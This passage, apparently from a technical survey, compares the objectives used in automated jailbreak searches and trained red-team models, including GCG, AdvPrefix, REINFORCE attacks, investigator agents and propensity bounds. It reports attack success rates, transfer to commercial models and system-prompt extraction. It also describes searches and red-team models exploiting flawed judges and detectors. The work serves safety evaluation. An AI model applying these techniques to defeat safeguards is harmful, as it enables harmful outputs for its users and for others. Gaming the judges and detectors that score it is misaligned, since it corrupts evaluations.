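| Gemma-2 | 11% | 42% | 40% |

Most of the gain came from replacing one opening with another. Both objectives require a single exact phrase, so they are about equally tight, but the new phrase is better chosen. It may take somewhat fewer bits to specify because AdvPrefix selects for probable openings, though it also tends to select longer ones. Accepting any of four openings makes the objective 2 bits looser if the four are equally likely, and this clearly helped only on Llama-3.1.

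A stronger search also helped more with a chosen opening than with the usual one. Doubling the length of the added text raised success with one chosen opening by 9 to 15 percentage points on the three newer models, while success with the usual opening stayed below 17%. When the search could write the entire prompt, success on Llama-3 was 14% with the usual opening and 80% with a chosen one, the result that Zhu and colleagues highlight. On Gemma-2, letting the search write the entire prompt lowered success with the usual opening to 7%, because the model gave even more unfaithful answers.

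The judge that helped choose the openings also scored these results, which could favour the new objective, but the relative gains persisted under three other judges. Zhu and colleagues say that none of the answers contained materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

### Which constraints reduce transfer

These results are for attacks on the source model. Yang and colleagues asked which parts of the fixed-opening loss keep an attack from transferring. Let aᵗ be the text that the model actually writes once an attack has succeeded, and let Lᵗ be the same loss computed for aᵗ instead of a. Suppose the first s tokens are enough to show that the model is complying. The loss then splits into three parts:

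L_fixed = L_pattern + L_safety + L_tail

L_pattern = L_fixed − Lᵗ

L_safety = the part of Lᵗ from tokens 1 to s

L_tail = the part of Lᵗ from tokens s + 1 to k

Only L_safety is necessary, and Yang and colleagues call the other two constraints superfluous. L_pattern, the "response pattern constraint", adds loss when the required phrase differs from the one the model would have written. L_tail, the "token tail constraint", adds loss when the model has clearly begun to comply but its next tokens don't exactly match the target. It penalizes trivial differences, such as whether a list heading is in bold.

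The split holds by definition, so it can't show which part reduces transfer. To find out, Yang and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, using 20 questions for the search and 200 for the test, all from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They developed universal prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on seven other models: Llama-2, Gemma, Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a late-2023 version of GPT-4. They ran everything three times, then repeated the experiment with Llama-2 as the source model and Llama-3 among the seven others. If the 20 questions were a subset of the 200, as the description suggests, the search had already used a tenth of the test questions.

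| Change to the fixed-opening search | Mean transfer from Llama-3 | Mean transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Later tokens relaxed | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Response pattern constraint removed | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both changes | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Relaxing the later tokens is the only change here that simply loosens the objective, and it did not help on its own. The small declines may be noise, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 20 points for individual models.

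The large gain came from removing the response pattern constraint, which Yang and colleagues did by changing the input to explicitly request the target opening. The loss still targets one exact phrase, but the model would now write that phrase anyway. The request is part of the attack, so the second model receives it too. With the new method, when models gave in, they reliably began their answers with the requested phrase, whereas their openings were unpredictable with the original objective.

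Of the rise from 18.4% to 50.3%, only the step from 44.8% to 50.3% can be attributed to loosening the objective. With Llama-2 as the source, the corresponding step is from 49.3% to 49.9%. Even these gains may partly reflect other changes, because the full method also puts the optimized text in a different part of the prompt.

For some models, though, the later tokens mattered a great deal. Once the response pattern constraint was gone, relaxing the later tokens raised transfer from Llama-3 to Llama-2 from 4.7% to 21.0%, while transfer to Qwen2 stayed near 88%. In a separate test, transfer to Llama-2 was 21% when the loss covered two tokens and 2.5% when it covered the whole target. These results fit the earlier point that loosening an objective helps if the dropped constraint was tied to one model. Formatting habits are such a constraint, and they seem to matter most against well-defended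 models, where few attacks work.

Transfer depended even more on the second model than on the objective. The best prompts found on Llama-3 worked 88% of the time on Vicuna but only 13.5% on GPT-4, and those found on Llama-2 worked only 5.2% of the time on Llama-3. Zou and colleagues had presented their original attacks as universal and transferable, but Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed this in 2024 after finding that such strings transferred inconsistently to other models. Results were similarly uneven for the baseline in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where prompts found on Llama-3 with the ordinary objective worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.2% on Llama-2 and 0.3% on Gemma. A string that works across many questions on its source model can therefore still fail on most other models.

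### Refusals in Shakespearean English

An objective can be much looser than any of these if it only lists what the model must not write. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu et al., 2024) describes a search that minimizes the probability of a list of standard refusals, so any other answer counts as success. Llama-2 met this objective without giving a harmful answer. It refused in the style of Shakespeare, telling one user who asked for help spying through a neighbour's webcam, "thou art but a scurvy knave".

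Geiping and colleagues give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. The mechanism is the same as in the near-zero-loss failures. Most outputs that avoid a few set phrases are harmless, and the search finds whichever is easiest to produce. The objective here is misspecified because it is too loose, whereas the fixed-opening objective is misspecified because its phrase is poorly chosen.

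Some very tight objectives also succeeded in the same work. With 256 added tokens, a search made Llama-2 output a chosen 15-digit number every time. Longer targets needed more added tokens, and the number needed may have grown faster than the target's length, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

Another search looked for strings that would make the model repeat its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's developer writes. The target was the exact text of those instructions, so it differed in every training example. On Llama-2, with system prompts not used in the search, the attacks shown reproduced between 63% and 90% of the text on average. Exact copying is about as tight as an objective can be, but the attacks still generalized to new inputs. Because the target kept changing, a string that produced only one text would have scored badly.

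### Scoring whole answers with a judge

More recent searches try to optimize something close to the ideal loss by having a judge score the model's answers. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, maximize the average score of the answers a model gives:

average of J(y) over answers y drawn from p(y | q, x)

If J(y) is an accurate probability that answer y is harmful, this average is the model's total probability of giving a harmful answer, so maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing L_ideal. The difficulty is that an answer is a string of separate tokens, which breaks the chain of gradients between the judge and the prompt. Geisler and colleagues get around this with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, which uses

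gradient ∝ average of J(y) × ∇ log p(y | q, x)

In practice, the search samples a few answers and compares each one's score with the average of the others. It then makes the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. The fixed-opening objective is the special case in which the sample is always the fixed phrase, with a score of 1.

With GCG as the optimizer and 200 HarmBench requests, replacing the fixed opening with the judge-scored objective raised success from 35% to 73% on Llama-3, from 32% to 56% on Llama-2 and from 63% to 87% on the larger of two Gemma models. On a version of Llama-3 with a defence called circuit breakers, the fixed opening succeeded only 2% of the time, which on its own would make the defence look nearly perfect. The judge-scored objective raised success to 23%, and to 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the undefended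 Llama-3 had given, though the 50% covers only requests on which the attack on the undefended model had worked.

Early in a search almost every answer is a refusal, so a loose objective gives the search little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep the fixed opening in the sample as a starting point. On Llama-3, the opening alone had a 35% success rate, and adding one random answer raised it only to 36%. Success rose to 56% when the search also kept the most likely harmful answer found so far, and to 73% when it included the model's most likely answer as well. In the run they trace step by step, the model gave other kinds of harmful answers without the fixed opening first becoming very likely, so the tight target was useful mainly for getting the search started.

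In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. Parallel experiments with a different optimizer used one HarmBench judge to guide the search and another to score the results. Success still rose on all five models, but less on the two Llamas, from 57% to 69% on Llama-3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama-2. The gain therefore does not come only from exploiting one judge's mistakes, although two judges from the same benchmark may well make similar errors.

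*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also maximizes a judge's score, but in two stages. The search first alters the model's current answer until the judge rates it unsafe, then looks for a prompt that makes the model give that answer. The objective is therefore loose until the search settles on a harmful answer, and tight after that. Huang and colleagues prove that solving both stages also solves the original problem, but the proof assumes that text varies continuously, which is only approximately true of the search.

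On Llama-3-8B, this method succeeded on about 85% of requests from AdvBench, another standard set, compared with 46% for GCG and 29% for AdvPrefix (averages over two judges). All methods stopped after 100 steps, whereas Geisler and colleagues ran GCG for 500 and Zhu and colleagues for 1,000. The short limit may explain why AdvPrefix did worse than ordinary GCG here, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. The new method took 7 hours of computing time and GCG took 43, so the new method's higher success rate did not come from longer computation.

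Huang and colleagues also tested transfer from Llama-3-8B to the 70-billion-parameter version. Their attack transferred 35% of the time on AdvBench and 44% on HarmBench, while the best of four other methods reached 26% and 18%. This is direct evidence that a looser objective can improve transfer, but it is weak because the two models belong to one family, the search used the same judge that scored the results, and the methods differ in more than their objectives.

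### What the judges get wrong

Every success rate above except the hand-labelled one depends on an automated judge, and judges disagree widely. Huang and colleagues had three general-purpose models score the attacks on Llama-3-8B.

| Judge | GCG | AdvPrefix | Huang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 77% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 20% | 78% |

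GCG's success rate ranges from 30% to 81%, depending on the judge. The ranking of the methods varies less than the rates do. Huang and colleagues' attack has the highest rate in this table under every judge, but another method, not shown here, scored one point higher with GPT-4o as the judge.

Zhu and colleagues compared three common judges, from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject, with hand labels. None of the judges mistook an outright refusal for a success, but they often counted incomplete and unfaithful answers as harmful, and all three did so with the answer about explosive seeds. They overstated success rates by up to 30 points, and StrongReject was the most accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers worked from the answers of older models, which mostly either refused or complied. On newer models, their own judge, which was told to check that answers were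 complete and faithful, agreed with the hand labels up to 9 points more often.

These errors affect comparisons between objectives as well as the rates themselves, so a lenient judge can hide much of the benefit of a better objective. The judge described earlier, which recognizes every harmful answer but also counts a third of the harmless ones as harmful, would turn a true success rate of 10% into 40% and one of 50% into 67%, shrinking a 40-point difference to 27. The distortion is probably larger for searches with a fixed opening, because they produce so many answers that open with agreement but contain nothing harmful. In the table above, the gap between GCG and Huang and colleagues' attack is 11 points under GPT-4o, the most lenient of the three judges, and over 30 points under the other two.

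Using a judge to guide the search creates the opposite risk, because the judge then serves as a reward model and the search can exploit its errors. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the judge carry over to the objective, but they saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. Huang and colleagues repeated their search with four different guiding judges, and success rates on Llama-3 stayed between 85% and 93%. They also scored answers with a judge that played no part in the search, which can reveal whether an attack has exploited one judge's quirks but not whether all the judges share a mistake, such as passing the explosive-seeds answer. Zhu and colleagues caught that mistake by reading the answers themselves.

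## Trained investigators: an exact sentence or a written criterion

A search such as GCG starts from scratch for each new request or set of requests. An investigator is a red-team model that does most of its searching during training, when it learns to read a stated goal and write a prompt that makes another model, the source model, meet it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators for both tight and loose goals. In string elicitation, the source model must write one exact string. In rubric elicitation, its answer must satisfy a rubric, for example by supporting the false claim that bulls are angered by the colour red. The source model was Llama-3.1 8B in both cases.

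### Two rewards

Let y be the target string, x the investigator's prompt and p the source model's probabilities. For exact strings, the investigator maximizes

string reward = average of log p(y | x)

This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, averaged over many target strings. A rubric consists of a question R about the answer and the wanted reply a, such as "yes". A judge v reads the source model's answer y*, and the reward is the log probability that the judge gives to a:

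rubric reward = average of log v(a | R, y*)

The source model produces y* by picking the most probable token at every step, so the two rewards differ in more than tightness. If a new prompt raises the probability of the target string from one in a billion to one in a million, the string reward goes up, even though the model would still almost never write the string. The rubric reward stays the same until the model's actual answer changes.

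Li and colleagues add two terms to either reward:

objective = reward + β₁ × diversity − β₂ × disfluency

diversity = average of −log π(x | goal)

disfluency = average of −log p(x)

π(x | goal) is the probability that the investigator writes x when given the goal. Diversity is high when the investigator spreads probability over many prompts, and disfluency is high when the source model assigns the prompts low probability, as it does with GCG's gibberish strings. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and the goal is a string y, the best possible investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) × p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this equals the probability that x came before y, given that the model wrote y, once the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

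### Training in stages

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues collected ordinary prompts, recorded the source model's answers and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. For the harmful goals, they used 110,163 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with a chatbot.

The investigator is next trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). It writes several prompts for each goal, and training makes it more likely to write the higher-reward prompt in each pair. DPO also keeps the investigator close to its earlier version, but a single setting controls both diversity and fluency.

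To control them separately, Li and colleagues train further investigators in rounds, using a method based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm from optimization theory. Each round repeats the preference optimization with a changed reward:

reward in a later round = log p(y | x) − λ × log π_earlier(x | y)

π_earlier is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds, and λ equals β₁ − β₂. A prompt that those investigators would rarely write gets a large bonus, while one that they already favour gets little. The final system draws on the investigators from all the rounds.

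### Success on the source model

Li and colleagues tested two sets of harmful goals from AdvBench and two sets of rubrics. The 574 harmful strings are sentences such as threats, and the source model had to reproduce each one exactly. The 50 harmful behaviours are requests that a model should refuse. The 3,600 hallucination rubrics are used to judge whether an answer supports a common misconception, and the 3,804 rubrics for aberrant behaviour describe symptoms from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The table shows the investigator's success rates with 25 tries at each goal.

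| Goal | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful behaviours | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Hallucinations | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate on harmful behaviours in their main comparison with other attacks. They also quote GCG's rates of 57% and 56% on the two harmful sets, but those rates are for Llama-2 and a different selection of test goals.

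The investigator gained more from optimization when the goal was tighter. An exact threat takes many bits to specify, so prompts that are only on the right topic almost never produce it. A rubric is much easier to satisfy by chance. If every hallucination rubric were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of 6.6% per prompt would be enough to reach 81.7% in 25 tries. Most of the success on rubrics therefore came from the supervised stage and the number of tries.

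Some of it also came from answers that few people would call failures. Under one hallucination rubric, an answer counts if it supports the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote the opening of a first-person vampire story, the source model continued it, and Li and colleagues present the result as a success. In their examples of aberrant behaviour, the investigator asks the model to rewrite a passage from the viewpoint of somebody who can't throw things away. The answer fits the description of hoarding because the prompt requested a hoarder. These rubrics are misspecified because they don't exclude fiction or role-play. Llama-3.1 8B was also both the model under test and the judge that supplied the reward, so the two may well share blind spots. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited the judge.

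Exact strings have a similar problem. In every round, the example prompts for harmful strings contain the target sentence and tell the model to repeat it. A model that repeats a threat on request has met the objective without threatening anyone. Exact matching shows with certainty whether the model wrote the sentence, but not why it did.

The test goals also resembled the goals the investigators trained on. To make the 5,000 training goals for each harmful task, Li and colleagues showed Llama-3.1 8B three test goals at a time and asked for more like them. High success on the test goals is therefore evidence that the investigators generalize to goals similar to their training goals, but little evidence that they generalize to unfamiliar ones.

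### Choosing a concrete answer first

The most direct way to train an investigator for rubrics is to reward each prompt with the judge's score. Li and colleagues tried this early on and found it worked poorly. They then split the task between two models. One reads the rubric and writes a concrete answer that would satisfy it. The other, the investigator, looks for a prompt that makes the source model write that answer, which is ordinary string elicitation. The answer-writing model and the investigator both go through the training stages described above.

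They compared the two approaches on rubrics that GPT-4o mini wrote about the source model's answers to everyday prompts. The score is the average log probability that the judge assigns to the wanted reply, so higher is better.

| Source of the prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Investigator after supervised fine-tuning only | −1.13 |
| Investigator optimized directly on the judge's score | −1.13 |
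| Investigator optimized through a concrete answer | −0.70 |
| The original everyday prompts | −0.77 |

Direct optimization did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. With a concrete answer as an intermediate step, the investigator did slightly better than the prompts the rubrics came from. The judge's typical confidence in the wanted reply rose from about 32% to 50%.

Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from a lack of early guidance, which Geisler and colleagues also encountered in jailbreak searches. Even while every answer fails the rubric, the probability of a concrete answer varies from prompt to prompt, which gives training a signal. Huang and colleagues' two-stage attack has the same advantage.

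A loose goal may therefore need a tight intermediate target. Such a target preserves more generality than a fixed opening phrase, because the first model generates it to fit the rubric and can propose different answers to the same rubric. Any answer that satisfies the rubric also still passes the final test. But this is one experiment on one source model with harmless rubrics. The two-stage method also trains an additional model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

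### Mode collapse and the penalty on repetition

Preference optimization made the investigators more successful but their prompts less varied. Li and colleagues measured this on 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had written as continuations of web text. The investigator's entropy, a measure of how varied its prompts are, fell from 0.90 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.40 after preference optimization. The investigator had learned mainly to put the target passage into the prompt and have the model repeat it.

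The next round, with its penalty on earlier prompts, raised entropy to 2.58, but the prompts were less effective. Many opened with a table of relevant facts instead of repeating the passage. A later round produced natural lead-ins, and by the fourth round the average prompt was nearly as effective as after preference optimization alone. The combined system had the best results when it could choose the best of several prompts for each passage, with an average log probability of −0.53, compared with −0.62 for the single investigator.

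On harmful strings, entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.11 and then rose to 1.70 by the fourth round, while the success rate stayed above 95% in every round. The example prompts all ask the model to repeat the sentence, so much of this variety is in wording. The prompts for harmful behaviours differ more in approach, from role-play to requests for a sample of bad advice, and their success rate was 80–88% in the later rounds.

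Greater variety helped only slightly on the rubrics when the number of tries was equal. Li and colleagues report that pooling the prompts from three rounds raised success on hallucinations to 93%, but the pool had 75 tries per rubric, while the figures in the earlier table are for 25. With 25 tries each, the combined system beat the single investigator by only 1.5 percentage points on hallucinations and 0.1 on aberrant behaviours. The later rounds may have changed so little because the penalty was weaker in these experiments, with λ at 0.1 compared with 0.5 for harmful strings and 2 for harmful behaviours.

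More preference optimization does not fix mode collapse. Success on harmful strings rose for several iterations and could then drop sharply as the investigator began to write gibberish. Li and colleagues suspect that by then it was learning from nearly identical prompts. The rounds with a penalty were more stable but brought little further gain after about the fourth.

### Do behaviours transfer better than strings?

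Li and colleagues also tried the prompts on models not used in training, including two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested GPT-4o with the attack in the system prompt and, separately, in the user's message. The last column gives the results when the supervised stage used UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, instead of WildChat.

| Model | Harmful strings | Harmful behaviours | Harmful behaviours, UltraChat |
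|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (source) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

With WildChat, the looser goal transferred better to every model. This fits the idea that loose objectives find more general failures, but it isn't a controlled test.

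The two goals are hard to compare mainly because they are also scored differently. A string attack fails if the second model changes a single word, while a behaviour attack succeeds if a GPT-4-based judge rates the answer harmful. Li and colleagues note that this judge produces some false positives. In the image experiments, stricter scoring alone cut the same pictures' success rate by a factor of three or more. Here the gap on the commercial models is less than a factor of three, so scoring could account for all of it.

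The behaviour goal was also tighter in training than its name suggests. Li and colleagues rewarded prompts for making an affirmative opening phrase likely, much as GCG does, and added a judge's score for harmfulness to discourage empty agreement. Both investigators were therefore trained to elicit particular strings, and the behaviour goal was looser because of the added judge and the final scoring.

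The small sample adds to the uncertainty. With 50 behaviours, 28% is 14 successes and 16% is eight. On GPT-4o, the difference between strings and behaviours was small enough to be chance when the attack was in the user's message. The other two differences on commercial models are probably too large to be chance.

The UltraChat results are the best reason for caution. When the investigator was trained on UltraChat instead of WildChat, transfer to the commercial models almost disappeared, even though the goal, the scoring and the success rate on the source model were unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that WildChat may contain attacks written by people, and an investigator that had learned from them could produce prompts that work on many models. In that case, the higher transfer of behaviours depends at least partly on the data used to train the investigator before the search. Li and colleagues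 do not report how strings transfer after training on UltraChat, which would have helped to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. They also took all the transferred prompts from the investigator without the repetition penalty, so the results don't show whether more varied prompts transfer better.

### The propensity bound

Success in 25 tries is a crude measure of very rare behaviours, and a judge gives little guidance to a search that almost never succeeds. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), by four of Li's co-authors at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound to address both problems. It is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers to a prompt satisfy a rubric.

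As Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, the method samples answers from a separate proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily than the model under test. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward for one such answer y to a prompt x:

λ × S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Here p is the model under test, q is the proposal model, S is the judge's score and λ is the weight of that score. In Burzyński and colleagues' version, S ranges from −100 to 0, with 0 for an answer that fully satisfies the rubric. The other two terms correct for the use of a different model by lowering the reward when q is much more likely than p to write the answer.

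The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. It follows that

average of the reward over answers from q ≤ log (average of exp(λS) over answers from p)

The quantity exp(λS) is 1 for a full score and close to 0 for a much lower one. The right-hand side is therefore roughly the logarithm of the behaviour's frequency, with partial credit for answers that nearly satisfy the rubric. Its negative is a softened form of the ideal loss for jailbreaks.

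The string reward is the special case of the propensity bound in which the proposal model always writes the same answer. Suppose that a prompt draws the behaviour from the original model once in 1,000 answers, spread evenly over 100 wordings, so that each wording has a probability of one in 100,000. If the proposal model always writes the same one of these wordings, log q is 0 and the bound is one in 100,000. This equals the string reward for that wording and understates the frequency of the behaviour a hundredfold. If the proposal model uses all 100 wordings equally, −log q adds log 100 and the bound reaches the true figure of one in 1,000. The bound gets tighter as the proposal model more closely imitates the ways in which the original model would misbehave.

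The correction matters because a natural-looking answer can still be rare. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a method for finding behaviours described in one sentence, steers the outputs of the model under test and reports the resulting conversations as findings. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the goal of encouraging self-harm, steering raised the judge's average score to 99.5%, while the best method that changed only the auditor's messages reached 66%. Token by token, the steered answers were at least as probable under the original model as unsteered ones. But every long answer is improbable as a whole, and a single unlikely word near the start can turn a refusal into a harmful reply, so token probabilities don't show how often the model would misbehave without steering. *BLOOM-WILT* defends the method on the grounds that developers can use an example for diagnosis and training, which they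 can't do with a probability.

Transluce used the propensity bound as the reward for training investigators to write realistic prompts. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the models tested were Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. In Schwettmann's example, the prompt describes feeling anxious and depressed, and Qwen suggests self-injury as a reminder of being alive. The user had not asked for this, so it is a more convincing failure than a requested role-play.

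The bound applies to the prompts that an investigator writes. Schwettmann notes that it does not show how likely the situations in those prompts are in real use, which is closer to the question behind Jones and colleagues' forecasts. A low bound could mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal model is a poor match.

The bound also doesn't guarantee a successful search. When Burzyński and colleagues trained investigators on one difficult behaviour at a time, the bound mostly failed as a reward. But investigators trained with it on eight behaviours together did better on held-out behaviours than those trained with two other methods.

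### Repairing the rubric

A propensity bound is only as reliable as the judge scores used to compute it. *WeirdChat*, a later Transluce project (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), found that automated searches often exploit gaps in a rubric, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. The project's first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation.

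Chowdhury and colleagues turned each rubric into a series of yes-or-no questions and used the searches to test it. A person read the conversations a search found and marked which ones really showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language model revised the rubric, and they repeated this until the two consistently agreed. This tightens a misspecified objective without overconstraining it.

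With these rubrics, they found over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models. They searched by gradually adapting prompts to a model and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. The patterns range from inventing a user's name to encouraging suicide. One model made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning grout, and another answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian.

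Chowdhury and colleagues estimated how often each behaviour occurs by sampling many more answers to the prompts. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers and others nearly every time. At these rates, developers can measure a behaviour without a bound by counting how often it appears, but the rates apply only to the prompts in the catalogue.

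## Red-team models: one broad harm score or many stated goals

Li and colleagues' investigators receive a new goal for each prompt they write. Earlier red-team models usually had a single goal, to make another model's answers score as high as possible on a detector of harmful text. This objective is loose because any kind of harm earns the reward, but it proved a poor way to find many kinds of harm. Developers have since moved towards long lists of stated goals.

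### One score, one trick

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The red-team model writes a question, the model under test replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. Training makes the red-team model more likely to write questions whose replies get high scores. The model under test was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions.

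Before any training, 3.7% of the red-team model's 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply from the chatbot, so the objective has a specificity of about 5 bits. After reinforcement learning, over 40% of questions did, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The red-team model had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write out the usual training objective:

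objective = average of R(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

R(y) is the harm score of the reply y, and π and π_ref are the red-team model's distributions over prompts now and before training. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β is the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the average score can't exceed the score of the single best prompt, so a model that repeats that prompt forever has a perfect strategy. With the penalty, the best possible red-team model writes each prompt x with probability proportional to

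π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where R(x) is the average score of the replies to x. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common before training, and their average scores are 0.4 and 0.3. If β is 0.1, the first kind becomes 2.7 times as common as the second. If β is 0.01, it becomes 22,000 times as common. The acceptance set still contains both kinds of failure, but the search returns only the slightly easier one. This is the same mode collapse that Li and colleagues saw in their investigators.

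A larger β keeps the prompts varied but makes them less effective. Perez and colleagues found one setting where the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those from paid human testers. Hong and colleagues instead added rewards for randomness and for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. In their tests on small models, this made the prompts more varied without reducing the share of toxic replies. But *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts can lose their effect as training goes on. These rewards also give the red-team model no information about which harms it has missed.

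### A separate goal for each attack

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem in two. A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with its own yes-no criterion. The red-team model then received one goal at a time. For jailbreaks, the reward for success was

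0.5 × probability that the answer meets the goal's criterion + 0.5 × general moderation score

The full reward also favoured attacks that resembled an example for the same goal. In a multi-step version, the red-team model made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward if the attempts differed from one another. The attacks were tested on GPT-4 Turbo, using 654 goals that were not among the 5,000 used in training. In the table, diversity is the average dissimilarity between attacks.

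| Reward in training | Success by moderation score | Success on the stated goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | Not reported | 0.24 |
| Moderation score | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Moderation score and novelty | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Moderation score and stated goals | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| The same, in several steps | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |

When rewarded only for the moderation score, the red-team model succeeded almost every time with nearly identical attacks. It never met the stated goal, but it was not rewarded for doing so. Even the models rewarded for meeting the goal mostly ignored it. An attack that ignores the goal but gets a full moderation score still earns half the reward, which helps explain this result. Multiplying the two parts of the reward would give such an attack nothing, but the reward might then provide very little guidance early in training.

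The stated goals may not have caused most of the gain in diversity either. When Beutel and colleagues varied the parts of the reward, similarity to the example attack contributed more to diversity than the goal's criterion did.

Stated goals worked better for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page. The same answer can be right for one user's request and wrong for another's, so no general harm score exists, and the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success. On new goals, the success rate rose from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the version, and diversity barely fell. The tasks differ in other ways, but it seems that red-team models pursue a stated goal more reliably when they can't earn reward more easily from a broad harm score.

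### NVIDIA: generated rubrics and unseen goals

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) dropped the broad harm score in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted a red-team model that could accept any goal stated in ordinary language, including goals that had no good detector at training time. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models that also supplies a detector for each goal.

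Of the 15 training goals, 12 concern offensive or sexual text, such as insults, threats, slurs and flirtation. The others are a well-known role-play jailbreak, Windows 10 product keys and antivirus test codes. The six goals listed for testing are quite different:

- malware
- code that exploits a web-template tool to run commands on another computer
- raw control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal
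- Python, Ruby or Rust code that imports packages which don't exist (three goals)

For each goal, a large Qwen model generated concrete examples, ways to disguise a request and a rubric of five yes-no questions. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. The red-team model, Qwen3-8B, wrote an attack for each prompt, and a judge applied the rubric to the answer. In the best version, a successful attack received a reward of 1, a failed attack 0 and a badly formatted attack −0.2. The instructions were more specific than the reward, because each prompt requested a particular example but any answer that satisfied the rubric for the general goal counted as a success.

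Padmakumar and colleagues withheld garak's detectors until the test on unseen goals. Training raised average success on the training goals from 34% to 85%. On the unseen goals, the same model's success rose from 21% to only 29%, although another version, trained against a different model, reached 38%. The skill therefore generalized to very different goals, but the gain was much smaller. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a judge with rubrics scored the training goals and garak's detectors scored the unseen ones. Padmakumar and colleagues don't report results with both methods on the same goals.

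The averages also hide large differences between goals. On some unseen goals, success was zero both before and after training because the generated prompts had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer matched it. For example, one detector checked for images whose web addresses leak personal data, but the prompts did not make clear that the answer had to contain an image. The malware detector accepts any recognizable code, harmless or not, and misses code in some languages, so a change in the success rate for malware is hard to interpret.

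Success on the 15 training goals was highest after three passes through the training prompts, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier.

In a pilot, Padmakumar and colleagues trained red-team models on one goal at a time, with garak's detector as the reward. The attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often than those from training on many goals. For the malware goal, the red-team model learned to request a vague "script for security purposes", which earned the reward because it produced code. They found few such tricks after training on many goals, but the number of goals may not explain the difference, because the pilot also used a different kind of reward. A detector that accepts any code would reward a vague request for a script no matter how many other goals there were.

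Having many goals did not by itself make the attacks more varied. On average, successful attacks were slightly less diverse after training than before. Adding a reward for diversity improved both diversity and success on unseen goals in one configuration but made training collapse in another.

### Jailbreak-Zero: policies instead of examples

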